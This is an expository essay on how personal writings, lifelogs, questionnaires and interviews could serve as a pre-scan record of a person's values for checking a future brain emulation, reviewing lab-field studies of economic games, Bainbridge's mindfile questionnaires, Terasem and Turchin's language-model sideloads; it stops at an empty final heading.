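# Personal writings, lifelogs and interviews as records of a person's values for brain emulation

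## What a value baseline is and which personal records could supplement it

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to build a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that person thinks and acts. Most researchers expect this to start with a scan fine enough to show single synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Software would then trace the cells and their connections, and a simulation would run the resulting network, with a virtual or robotic body for senses and movement. Nobody has done this for a human. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest piece of human brain mapped at that resolution was about one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

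A value baseline is an account of a person's values, recorded before their brain is scanned. If emulation ever worked, someone would have to compare the emulation with this record to check whether it still cared about the same things as the original person. The baseline must be made before the scan because mapping a brain at synaptic resolution destroys it. The original person could not be tested alongside the emulation, and other people's memories would be the only source for anything missing from the baseline.

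The usual proposal for a baseline is a laboratory battery, which is a fixed set of questionnaires, moral dilemmas and economic games that the person completes under controlled conditions. But people also leave letters, messages, phone logs and bank statements, and some give long interviews. The term "personal record" covers all such evidence from outside the laboratory battery, whether it comes from a person's life or from their own account of it.

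### Why matching neural activity would not be enough

A model that reproduced every relevant process in a person's brain, in every situation, would presumably make the choices that the person would have made. No test could show that a model does this, because any comparison covers only a sample of cells over a limited time. For a human, the sample would also be small. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send), and that recordings from human neurons come from very small volumes in clinical settings. ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, uses recordings from larval zebrafish. A model receives ten seconds of activity, predicts the next thirty, and is scored on its average error across more than 70,000 neurons. A good average can hide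 a large error in a few cells, and thirty seconds is too short to show how a person weighs loyalty against honesty.

Better recordings would not solve two problems. First, different circuits can produce identical activity, so a model can fit all the recorded data and still respond differently from the brain in a new situation. Second, as Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, researchers generally cannot tell what spikes mean. An engineer who found a mismatch in some group of cells could not know whether it affected the person's sense of fairness or their taste in music.

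Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation, a brain emulation organisation, therefore want to test the individual as well as the network. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics correspond to the real person's, and they would measure it by comparing the two's score profiles across a battery of standardised tests. The emulation should match the person's weaknesses as well as their strengths, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Their examples include the N-back task (spotting when a letter repeats the one from N steps earlier), the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how flexibly someone changes strategy when the feedback changes, and tests of language, motor skill, social cognition and prosocial behaviour. They would add personal items, such as specific memories or skill in the person's own profession.

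They acknowledge that no canonical battery of tests exists, that nobody knows which scores would be good enough, and that even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. They also expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift because the person has left a biological body behind, and they suggest a first round of tests directly after the upload. Testing that early would limit the effect of slow drift on the results, but it would not distinguish a flawed copy from a faithful copy of someone who has just been through an enormous change, which is the distinction that matters for values.

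Zanichelli and colleagues focus on neurons and animals when they discuss verification. They start from a rule in the 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which tolerates any deviation smaller than the brain's "noise floor", the variation that appears when the same brain repeats the same trial. They also describe an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if observers cannot distinguish its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build dams. Since no single measure would be enough, they favour a suite that combines predicted activity, behaviour and responses to deliberate interference with cells. In one table, they also grade models on "personality-defining characteristics", from no traits to a complete profile. However, they offer no way to measure that profile, and they set personality preservation aside in their preface.

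Neither work asks for a test of values. Prosocial behaviour comes closest, but it reflects only some of a person's values. An emulation might help strangers as often as the person did but no longer care about tradition or its own independence.

### Values, preferences and habits

A woman buys fair-trade coffee at the same shop every Saturday. She values fairness towards people she will never meet, which also shapes how she votes and where she gives to charity. She also has a preference for dark roast over light, and a habit of going to the shop on Saturdays without deciding to. Her receipts look the same whichever of these led her to buy the coffee, so we can only distinguish them when something changes. If the shop drops the fair-trade brand and she goes to another shop, the value was probably at work. If she buys what is on the shelf, it may have been habit all along, or she may have been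 tired that day. An emulation could keep the habit and the preference but lose the value, and its purchases could still match hers for months.

A value in this sense is a lasting priority that guides a person's choices across situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built the most widely used theory of values. His *Basic Human Values* sorts them into ten broad types by the goal each expresses.

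| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would harm others or break norms |
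| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

The coffee buyer's concern for distant growers falls under universalism. Nearly everyone gives some weight to each of the ten values, so her ranking of them is what characterises her in the theory. The values form a circle in which neighbours share a motivation and opposites conflict. Self-direction and stimulation conflict with security, conformity and tradition, while power and achievement conflict with universalism and benevolence. Hedonism sits between stimulation and achievement. Samples from 67 nations support this structure.

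Schwartz (2022) argues that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions. They become aware of them when a choice sets two cherished values against each other, and the trade-off between those values then guides what they do. Evidence of what someone gave up is therefore more informative than a list of things they approve of. The order of a person's values can also change over a lifetime. People tend to raise the importance of values they can easily attain and lower the importance of those that circumstances block, although the reverse holds for power and security. A baseline therefore needs a date, because one recorded twenty years before the scan might no longer describe the person's values.

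### What a laboratory battery contains

The standard self-report test of Schwartz's values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate, on a six-point scale, how similar each person is to themselves. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* quotes an item for self-direction that begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." Researchers often subtract each respondent's average rating from their individual ratings, so that the result shows priorities rather than a general tendency to agree. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* lists versions in use with 21, 40 and 57 items. The longest splits Schwartz's ten values into 19 narrower ones. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch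 gave it to 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups.

That is a good record for comparing groups, where individual errors average out. A value baseline would compare one person with one emulation, and the PVQ is less precise for that. Internal consistency, normally between 0 and 1, measures how closely the answers to a scale's items move together. The study of patients with mental disorders, which used the 21-item version, reported figures from 0.60 to 0.74. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, which used the 57-item version, reported 0.87 for its best scale. If these figures are treated as estimates of reliability, the usual formula for measurement error implies that at 0.60 a score would have to change by about 1.75 standard deviations (the typical spread between people) to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.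 At 0.87 it would still have to change by about one standard deviation. A single questionnaire before and after emulation would therefore not reliably detect even a large drop in a person's score for tradition.

The rest of the battery consists of choices. In the best-known moral dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the respondent says whether they would pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The same comparison of value models used a nine-item economic game in which participants chose among three ways of assigning points to themselves and an unknown person. An item might offer 500 points each, or 560 for oneself and 300 for the other, or 500 for oneself and 100 for the other. Choosing the first or third option means giving up the extra 60 points in the second, either for an equal split or for a larger lead over the other person.

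### Two questions that sort personal records

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would most likely make one up. They call such a model a simulation because it matches outputs without reproducing their causes. This is a sound objection to rebuilding a person from written records. It has less force against using a diary to check an emulation, since a few hundred well-chosen facts about a person can reveal that a copy is bad, even though they are far too few to build a good one.

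How useful a record is for checking depends a good deal on whether somebody made it to document the person and whether it shows what the person says or what the person does.

| | Shows what the person says | Shows what the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Made for the purpose | Interviews; the questionnaires in a mindfile | Lifelogs from a camera worn to document a life |
| Made for another reason | Letters; messages | Lifelogs that build up by themselves, such as a phone's location history; bank statements |

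Several kinds of record fit more than one category. A message refusing a friend a loan is both talk and conduct, because sending it is the refusal. A lifelog is a continuous, mostly automatic record of what a person does, sees or says, so it can capture both conversation and conduct, and its row depends on why the person switched it on. A mindfile is a collection of personal records that someone assembles to build a model of the person. It is assembled deliberately, but much of its content may be old letters and photographs that nobody intended for such use. Interviews belong in the first cell, and they have recently been used to create language-model twins, which are language models given data about one person and asked to respond as that person would.

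People who know what a record is for can shape it. Linssen and Koene mention that test-takers may present themselves as better or worse than they are, exaggerate or answer carelessly, and that designers can include items to catch inconsistencies. An interviewer can also check for inconsistencies by returning to a subject. A letter has no such safeguard, and although its writer did not have a future emulation in mind, they may well have been trying to impress the recipient. Conduct is not always better evidence of values, because money and employers often limit what people can do.

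### Judging what a record predicts

Test-retest agreement is how often people give the same answer when someone asks them again later. It serves as a benchmark for prediction, as the noise floor does for neural activity, because an emulation can't fairly be expected to agree with a person more often than the person does. A model can still score above this benchmark. Suppose someone gives the first of two possible answers nine times in ten, independently each time. Two askings will agree in 82 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), and a faithful emulation should match the person at about that rate. A model that always gave the first answer would match the person 90 percent of the time, but it would be a worse copy because it would never give the second answer.

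A held-out item is a question or decision that researchers keep back from a model to test its predictions. Someone building a model from the coffee buyer's letters might withhold everything about the year she left her job, then ask the model what she did. If the model has already read the answer, it can score well by repeating it. Brain modellers also test networks against held-out neural activity. The diary example suggests a stricter test, in which the held-out decisions come from situations unlike any in the material, because an imitation is most likely to fail there.

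Experimental control means that the researcher sets the situation and varies one feature at a time, so any change in the person's choice can be attributed to that feature. In the points task, a researcher can raise the number of points the person gives up for an equal split from 60 to 100 and then to 200, and see when they stop choosing it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar need for control in neuroscience, where passive recordings are consistent with many different models of a circuit and experimenters have to stimulate or silence cells to decide between them.

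Personal records capture a life passively and rarely preserve the choice set, the options the person actually had when deciding. This matters because circumstances can keep people from acting on their values. Schwartz notes that parents of young children avoid risky activities however much they value stimulation, and that people with strongly ethnocentric friends find it hard to express universalism. A laboratory battery gives everyone the same fixed options, but it asks about hypothetical trolley dilemmas and small numbers of points. Letters and bank statements cover real decisions, such as leaving a job or taking in an ailing father, along with years of their consequences.

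## How well laboratory measures predict decisions in ordinary life

Economic games belong in a battery only if people who share money in a laboratory also share it elsewhere. Economists have tested this by measuring the same people inside and outside the laboratory. Most of these studies use social preference games, in which players divide real money and researchers infer altruism, trust or fairness from how they divide it. The studies usually report a correlation, which is 0 if people's play is unrelated to their conduct outside the laboratory and 1 if the two match perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in people's outside conduct that their play accounts for, which is 16 percent for a correlation of 0.4.

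### Donations in Zurich and favours in London

Every semester, the University of Zurich's registration renewal form asks students whether they want to give 7 francs to a fund that lends to students in financial difficulty and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. They decide at home, and the university keeps their answers. Benz and Meier (2008), in *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?*, compared these answers with some of the same students' choices in two classroom experiments. In one, 99 students received 12 francs and chose how much to give to the same two funds. In the other, 83 students received 18 francs and could give to two charities unconnected with the university. None of them knew that researchers would look up their registration decisions.

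Classroom giving to the two funds correlated at 0.28 with the students' average donation over the previous four semesters and at 0.40 with that over the next four. For classroom giving to the unrelated charities, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Benz and Meier call these correlations rather strong by the standards of psychology, where hardly any study has found a correlation above 0.3 between a person's behaviour in two different situations. The amounts were harder to compare, because the form offered only fixed sums and the classroom allowed steps of half a franc. Still, students who had given nothing in four semesters gave an average of 8 of their 12 francs in class.

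Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested more games against more kinds of behaviour and found almost no relationship. Their 363 volunteers, mostly current and former University of London students, came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics (LSE) on three days of the same week. On the second day they played seven games, which were versions of four standard ones:

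- In the dictator game, one player divides £10 with another, who has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the division, and then both get nothing.
- In the trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return.
- In the public good game, four players pay into a fund that the experimenter doubles and splits equally.

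On the third day, participants did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and met a research assistant on their way out. Each person got one of five requests: to help carry two boxes to the basement, to lend a phone, or to give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Of those asked to carry the boxes, 88 percent did, and 33 percent of those asked to give to the environmental charity did.

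Only one of the 48 correlations between game decisions and these behaviours was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. This was the correlation of 0.54 between the money people sent in the trust game and their donations to the children's charity. The 48 include a measure that pools the three kinds of donation. LSE's summary of the published study counts 40 correlations, of which one was significant before correcting for the number of tests and none was afterwards. People did not play at random, since most of their decisions in different games correlated with each other, in six cases above 0.4.

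The groups were small, with between 44 and 73 people facing each request, and some of the game decisions came from only half of the participants. In a group of 50, an underlying correlation of 0.21 would reach significance only about three times in ten, so any single null result is weak evidence. The 40 results are more informative together, because about ten should have been significant if every underlying correlation had been 0.21.

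The journal version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), *On the external validity of social preference games*, also includes a meta-analysis of earlier comparisons. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7 percent of the correlations in that meta-analysis were significant and that the average was 0.14. A game with that correlation accounts for about 2 percent of the differences in how people behave outside the lab. The true average may be lower, because positive results are easier to publish.

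### Levitt and List's argument and Camerer's reply

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, had already given reasons to expect a gap. They model the satisfaction, or utility, that person *i* gets from an action as the sum of a moral part and a financial part:

*Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v)*

Here *a* is the action, *v* is the money at stake, *n* is the strength of the social norm against the action, and *s* is how closely others are watching. *W* is the effect on the person's wealth, and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. When the most profitable action feels wrong, the person gives up some money to avoid it. Changing the stakes, norms or scrutiny in a laboratory can therefore change a person's choice even if their values stay the same.

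Levitt and List describe scrutiny more fully than the other differences. Participants know that a researcher is recording what they do, and the psychologist Martin Orne, whom Levitt and List cite, observed that people accept almost any request once they hear "This is an experiment". Levitt and List expect scrutiny to make participants look more generous than they are elsewhere. In Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, Levitt says he would probably give more in church if the Pope were passing the hat. The Zurich students who gave in class but never on the form fit this explanation.

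Higher stakes should usually make people care more about their own wealth relative to fairness. Someone who splits £10 equally might fight hard over an inheritance. Levitt and List acknowledge that this need not always hold and mention a rival model in which higher stakes don't change contributions.

Context includes the norms and relationships that are missing from a laboratory game. Someone who would never refuse a neighbour may feel no obligation to an anonymous "Player 2". People may also feel more entitled to keep money they have earned than money a researcher has just given them.

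People who volunteer for experiments may be unusual, a problem known as self-selection. *Do lab experiments misrepresent social preferences* offers evidence against one version of this problem, because students who gave more in an unrelated donation outside the laboratory were no more likely to take part in experiments. In a trust experiment, people from the general population returned more money than students did. Self-selection matters less for a value baseline, which has to describe only the person who agreed to the tests, but it still affects how far correlations from student volunteers apply to people who might want an emulation.

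Colin Camerer, an experimental economist, replied to Levitt and List in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011). He argued that experiments are supposed to establish how incentives, rules and information affect behaviour in general, and that they need not imitate any particular setting outside the laboratory. He also pointed out that low stakes and close scrutiny are design choices that an experimenter can change.

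The two sides relied on different evidence. Levitt and List drew on research into how people behave when they know they are being studied, and on List's experiments with sports-card dealers, in which sellers were more generous to buyers in the laboratory than in the market. Camerer relied on studies that closely matched a laboratory task to an outside setting, and found that results from the two settings mostly agreed. He also re-examined List's data and thought the difference less certain than List had. Part of the disagreement is about whether laboratory measures must predict how generous people are or only who is more generous than others. Scrutiny could make everyone more generous in the laboratory without changing who is most generous, so average giving could differ between the two settings even if individuals' giving in one was highly correlated with their giving in the other.

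Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested how much better a laboratory game predicts behaviour when it closely resembles the real situation. They recruited 440 people, mostly current and former students of one university, and had groups of about 100 play different versions of the dictator game. A few days later, a woman with a bucket asked the participants to give to a charity as they crossed a campus square with €15 they had just received. Each version of the game added one feature of that encounter.

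| Version of the game | What it added | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; the recipient was another participant | 0.21 |
| Charity | A similar charity received the money | 0.18 |
| Earned money | Participants first earned the €5 by typing sequences of characters | 0.58 |
| Face to face | An assistant with a bucket asked for the donation at the laboratory door | 0.65 |

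Earning the money made by far the largest difference, and the last increase was small enough to be due to chance. The standard game predicted poorly, as Levitt and List would expect, and a closely matched one predicted well, as Camerer would expect. But by the last version, participants were doing almost the same thing twice. The added features also did not improve predictions of whether people would look into volunteering when invited by email a few weeks later. A battery built this way would need a separate task for each decision that mattered, and nobody can stage a realistic version of leaving a job or taking in a sick father.

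### What a weak correlation can mean

A low correlation might mean that the game does not measure the value at all. A player's choices may instead depend on how well they understood the rules or what they think the researchers want to see. This would fit the London results, where people played fairly consistently from game to game but their play did not predict whether they would help.

Measurement noise could produce the same result even if the game did measure the value. The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. When two measures are imperfect, the correlation we observe is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose generosity in a game and generosity outside it have a true correlation of 0.5, the game has a reliability of 0.6, and a single act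 outside it has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.21. The low reliability of a single act is plausible because the act also depends on circumstances, such as whether someone asked to carry a box has a bad back or a train to catch.

Averaging more acts reduces this noise. Under the same assumptions, the average of ten comparable acts would have a reliability of about 0.81, and the observed correlation would rise to about 0.35. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, found this pattern when they tracked people's prosocial acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly but did much better as the researchers pooled more acts and more rounds of play. However, participants reported the daily acts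 themselves, by reconstructing their days.

Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap in Zurich. Students' decisions on the form correlated at about 0.8 from one semester to another, so an average over four semesters has a reliability of about 0.94 as a measure of how they respond to that form. The classroom donation was a single decision, so we can assume a reliability of 0.6 for it. Correcting for both reliabilities raises the observed correlations between giving in class and giving on the form from 0.25–0.40 to 0.33–0.53, still well below the 1 we would expect if noise explained the whole gap.

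The remaining possibility is that people act on different values in the game and outside it. The best evidence for this comes from a much larger study, *Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2024), in which 8,952 Danes aged 20 to 64 chose online between ways of dividing money with a stranger. The study linked these choices to tax records of donations, which charities report directly and taxpayers cannot alter.

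Some choices measured how much people dislike having more than others. A participant could take 188 kroner and give the stranger the same, or take 212 and leave the stranger 112, so choosing equality cost the participant 24 kroner and gave the stranger 76 more. Other choices measured how much people dislike having less. In these, the unequal option gave the participant 212 kroner and the stranger 264, so choosing 188 each cost the participant 24 kroner and the stranger 76. People often showed both dislikes, and a simple fairness score would count both as a preference for equality.

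Disliking having more than others and disliking having less predicted opposite behaviour. With income, education and many other differences held constant, the people who most disliked having more were 8 percentage points more likely to have given to humanitarian aid than those who minded it least. The people who most disliked having less were about 5.5 points less likely to have given. These effects are large when only 12.4 percent of the sample gave at all, and a game that combined the two dislikes in one score could miss both. They would still be of little use for describing one person, because the gap for disliking having more, 8.9 points before adjustment, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08, partly because so few people gave.

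Researchers can't easily settle which explanation is right because they have no agreed list of what each game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that a researcher can dismiss a null result by saying the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, and can justify a positive one with an analogy invented afterwards. They reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals, 34 of which named settings outside the laboratory where the games should apply. Of those 34, 32 percent mentioned social and household interactions, such as bargaining within a couple, and 21 percent mentioned charity. The comparisons in Zurich, London and Denmark tested donations and small favours to strangers, so they give no evidence about how someone treats a partner or a friend.

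### How much this leaves for personal records

If an emulation divided £10 as the original person had, that would be weak evidence that it would also treat people as that person did. But the correlations do not show how often a flawed emulation would pass such a test, because they describe differences between living people, and an error in copying a brain could change behaviour in other ways. For example, an error might disrupt play in every game, and it could then be detected with the games even though they predict donations badly.

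None of these studies tried to predict behaviour from letters, messages or interviews. But the Zurich registration forms are personal records in the sense used here, and what a student had done on the form in another semester predicted their decision much better than the classroom experiment did. The correlations were about 0.8 for the form and at most 0.40 for the experiment.

This advantage may not extend beyond the form. The ticked boxes, like the coffee buyer's receipts, could reflect a habit rather than a value. Records probably also depend on the situation, as the games do. If giving to a charity at the laboratory door did not help predict interest in volunteering, there is little reason to expect that a donation receipt would.

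Records have an advantage in quantity. A bank account may show hundreds of gifts, loans and refusals over twenty years, and averaging them would remove much of the noise that makes a single act so uninformative. Researchers can repeat a game, as in the study with seven occasions, but they can't collect twenty years of behaviour shortly before a scan. But averaging only removes errors that vary from one occasion to the next. If someone gave every year because their employer expected it, more years of receipts would make them look more generous without providing better evidence that they were.

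These comparisons all concern generosity, trust and helping, which fall mostly under benevolence and universalism in Schwartz's list of values. None of them estimates how well a battery's scores for tradition, security or self-direction predict behavior, so they don't show how much a baseline would have to rely on other records for those values.

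## Collections assembled on purpose: mindfiles, mass questionnaires and sideloads

Economic games measure generosity and trust, which are a small part of what people care about. A few people have tried to record the rest on purpose, mostly hoping that someone could use the record to rebuild a person after death. They collected beliefs, tastes, memories, jokes and turns of phrase, and one wrote questionnaires with tens of thousands of answers. A collection too thin to rebuild anyone could still, like the diary, be useful in a baseline if it contains evidence of values.

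### Bainbridge's questionnaires

Bainbridge (2006), a sociologist who had run the sociology programme at the US National Science Foundation, described two ways to capture a personality. The neuro-structural way charts the connections between neurons, as whole brain emulation would. He suspected that it could not transfer anyone's personality until the technology was mature, because researchers might not be able to interpret one connection without modelling all the others. The behavioural way records a person's words, actions and physical reactions. This record is never complete, but it improves gradually, and researchers can often capture an aspect of personality long before they can reproduce it. Bainbridge therefore wanted to immediately start recording people who were likely to die soon. He presented the two approaches as alternatives, whereas a value baseline would use the behavioural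 record to check the emulation.

Bainbridge's main tool was the questionnaire. In Survey 2000, an online survey supported by the National Geographic Society, he had asked an open question about what the world would be like in a century. About 20,000 people answered, and he picked out 2,000 distinct predictions. These became a program called The Year 2100, in which a person rates each prediction twice, once for how good it would be and once for how likely it is. The ratings measure the person's optimism in twenty areas of life. The predictions that the person rates as very good but unlikely make up what he calls the person's utopia.

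By 2006 Bainbridge had eleven programs of this kind, with a total of 22,000 items and 44,000 ratings. They covered beliefs, emotions, experiences, food, preferred actions, word associations and self-descriptions. Another program, which he was still developing, would collect twenty emotional ratings for each of 4,000 standard events and 1,000 episodes from the person's own life, or 100,000 ratings in all. At five seconds a rating, the eleven programs would take about 61 hours and the new one another 139. Bainbridge imagined people recording the core of the material at a retreat of a few days, then adding to it at home over the years.

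The programs that deal with values most directly are Self and Self II. Bainbridge had people rate each of a long list of personal descriptions twice, first for how good or bad it is and then for how well it describes them. He took the first rating as a measure of their values and the second as a measure of their self-image. Someone might rate taking time out for others as very good but admit that they rarely do it. PVQ respondents rate only how similar a described person is to them, so the PVQ doesn't separately measure what they admire. With both ratings, a tester could tell whether an emulation had stopped admiring helpfulness or had only come to see itself as less helpful.

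The large number of items would also help. If a short scale has a reliability of 0.60, the standard formula for lengthening a test predicts that a scale with ten times as many items of the same quality would reach 10 × 0.6 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 0.94. The smallest statistically significant change in one person's score would then fall from about 1.75 standard deviations to about 0.7. But someone would first have to sort Bainbridge's items by which of Schwartz's values they measure, which Bainbridge did not do. Adding items would also not reduce errors that affect every answer in the same way, such as those caused by a wish to look kind.

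The largest published use of the value ratings shows another weakness. In *Ideal Personalities* (Bainbridge, 2011), 3,267 Americans used a phone app to rate 100 personal descriptions from 1 (bad) to 8 (good). The descriptions came from a public-domain test of the "Big Five", the five broad traits into which psychologists most often divide personality. Bainbridge took the 25 highest-rated descriptions and looked for groups that people tended to rate alike. One group was about intellect, such as being quick to understand things, and another was about sympathy, such as having a soft heart. Because the groups separated clearly, he inferred that people differ a good deal in how they rate the two.

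The ratings pick up differences in what people admire, but respondents did not have to choose between qualities. A person could give the top mark to both intelligence and kindness, and the two groups scored about equally high overall. Separate ratings therefore don't capture the conflicts between values that matter in Schwartz's theory. Bainbridge also did not compare the ratings with anything the respondents had done. *Whole-Personality Emulation* (Bainbridge, 2012) presented data from the same 3,267 people to illustrate how to capture personalities for artificial agents in a virtual world. It proposes a use for the ratings without establishing whether they describe anyone accurately.

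Bainbridge knew questionnaires would miss things. He wrote that people may not be aware of their own habits, and he imagined video games designed to put a person in difficult situations and record what they did. *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, an early outside survey of the field, called the few existing tools for capturing personality primitive and not widely used.

### The Terasem hypothesis

Martine Rothblatt, a satellite radio and biotechnology entrepreneur who leads the Terasem Movement, backed Bainbridge's phone app. Bainbridge's 2006 article began as a lecture at a Terasem workshop. Terasem popularised the word "mindfile" and built its work on the hypothesis that future consciousness software, which it calls mindware, may be able to turn a sufficiently detailed mindfile into a "conscious analog" of the person (quoted in Turchin, *Digital Immortality*, 2018).

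The hypothesis is worded cautiously, using "may" and describing the result as an analogue of the person. It is also very hard to refute. Nobody has said how much detail is sufficient, and the software does not exist yet, so supporters could blame any failure on too little detail in the mindfile or on unfinished mindware.

Terasem offered two websites for building mindfiles, LifeNaut and CyBeRev. People used them to store photographs, videos and documents and to describe themselves, and LifeNaut could present the result as a talking avatar. Such a mindfile may contain both an old holiday video and a recent answer about the person's religious beliefs, made for very different reasons. Each item in a mindfile used as part of a baseline would therefore need a note of when and why the person made it.

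Rothblatt proposed that a group of psychologists should test the copy's success by examining it, and also suggested recognition by the person's social circle as a test. Turchin compares the psychologists' examination to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell it from a human. If the psychologists had only the mindfile, they would be checking the copy against the material used to build it, and would not know to look for any value the mindfile lacked. Friends and relatives have independent knowledge, but they know the person in particular roles, and a colleague, for example, may never have seen how the person treats a dependent parent.

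Terasem's contributors were still discussing the approach almost two decades after Bainbridge's lecture. In 2025, Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* included Ruben Novoa's "Mindfile and Mindware: Where are we on the path?" and an article by Bainbridge on the revival of social intelligence, part of which is about interviewing the deceased.

### Which facts to collect

Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher and writer on life extension, starts from a practical limit. Most people could not spend more than about 100 full days describing themselves, which he thinks would produce at most 10,000 pages, or about 10 megabytes of text. The aim of what he calls digital immortality is to leave enough information for a future superintelligent AI to rebuild the person, so those pages have to hold the right facts. He argues that a fact is worth collecting if it meets three conditions:

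- It is predictive, meaning that it helps to forecast what the person will do.
- It is unique, meaning that it distinguishes the person from other people.
- It is valuable, meaning that it matters to the person or to those who know them.

Turchin judges facts about a person by whether they are predictive, unique and important to who that person is. The number of someone's fingers is predictive but not unique, while the shape of a fingernail is unique but matters to nobody. The exact minute at which someone's alarm clock rings is both predictive and unique, but changing it by a minute would make almost no difference to who they are. Their preference for Vermeer over Raphael matters more, although it predicts less because they seldom look at either. Turchin thinks works of art meet all three conditions best, because an artist's style carries over from one work to the next and people put the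 best of themselves into their art.

Turchin leaves out what everyone shares because a future AI could fill it in from general knowledge of humans. This is a sensible way to save space when rebuilding someone, but checking an emulation requires different facts, because nothing would fill in a common trait that the emulation lacked. If a fault in the scan removed a person's reluctance to hurt others, that would be one of the worst changes possible, and a record that omitted this reluctance as too ordinary would not help anyone notice the loss.

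A second problem with ranking facts by predictive power is that it favours routine, because Turchin links a fact's predictive power to how much future behaviour it covers. The coffee buyer's Saturday trip to the shop predicts fifty mornings a year. If she once resigned from a job because her employer asked her to lie to customers, that fact predicts almost nothing about an ordinary week, but it is far better evidence of what she would give up for honesty. Turchin also suggests that we could probably ignore how a person would react to things they have never experienced. But waking up without a body would be such an experience for an emulation, and its makers would want to know which of its values ought to survive it.

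People may also describe the values they wish they had instead of the ones they have. Turchin would let people describe an idealised self, with instructions on how the AI should improve them. He mentions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who kept boxes of his father's letters, said a replica could be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived. Someone who wishes they were braver might welcome an idealised version of themselves. But if the baseline recorded only the bravery they wished for, a faithful emulation would look cowardly by comparison. Bainbridge's separate ratings for what is good and what is true of oneself would at least distinguish the ideal from the actual self.

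Turchin recommends recording thoroughly about every ten years and more briefly every year, because work, family and grief change people. These dated records would give testers a baseline for how much a person's stated priorities normally change in a year, so they could check whether the emulation's priorities had changed more.

### How a sideload is made

By 2024 language models could take in whole books as part of a prompt, the text that a user gives a model to work from. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) used this ability to build a model of Turchin, who was still alive and could correct it. The term comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying man adjusts a computer model of himself until he can no longer tell it from the original. The method needs no brain scan or superintelligence. The person sorts their mindfile into several parts, and the language model uses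 each part differently.

| Part | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-loader | About 30 general rules for imitating a person, with the person's name, place and situation | Sets up every conversation |
| Core facts | 100 to 500 of the most predictive facts, with a dated biography and sketches of friends and family | Influences every answer |
| Long-term memory | Separate memories, each with a date and place; in Turchin's case mostly 15 years of diaries | The model searches it when a question calls for it |
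| Historical facts | Details of the past that the person often no longer remembers | The person mines it for new core facts |
| Style file | Chat logs | Gives the model wording and tone to copy |

Turchin and Sitelew think a complete list of core facts matters most. If the list includes a forgettable memory, the sideload mentions it far too often. If an important fact is missing, every answer can be worse. Turchin's file of core facts and related material was about 300,000 tokens long, and his memory file about 800,000 (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes). Many models at the time could take only a shortened version of the core facts file and none of the memory file.

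Once the sideload can talk, the person tests it with typical and random questions and shows the harder answers to a friend. If it gets a fact wrong, they add facts. If it sounds wrong, they add examples of style or rules such as "be less rude" or "increase kindness threefold". If the format breaks down, they repair the prompt-loader or try a different language model. They test it again after making changes.

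These corrections could provide evidence that a collection of old papers cannot, because the person responds to particular statements made in their name. If someone reads "I would have reported my brother to the police" and objects, a careful record would keep the objection as new evidence. But an instruction to triple the kindness reflects how kind the person thinks they are. A man who believes himself generous will keep correcting a stingy sideload until it is generous, even if his bank statements show that he gives little away. The finished sideload would then reproduce his mistaken view of himself.

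### Turchin's scores for his own sideload

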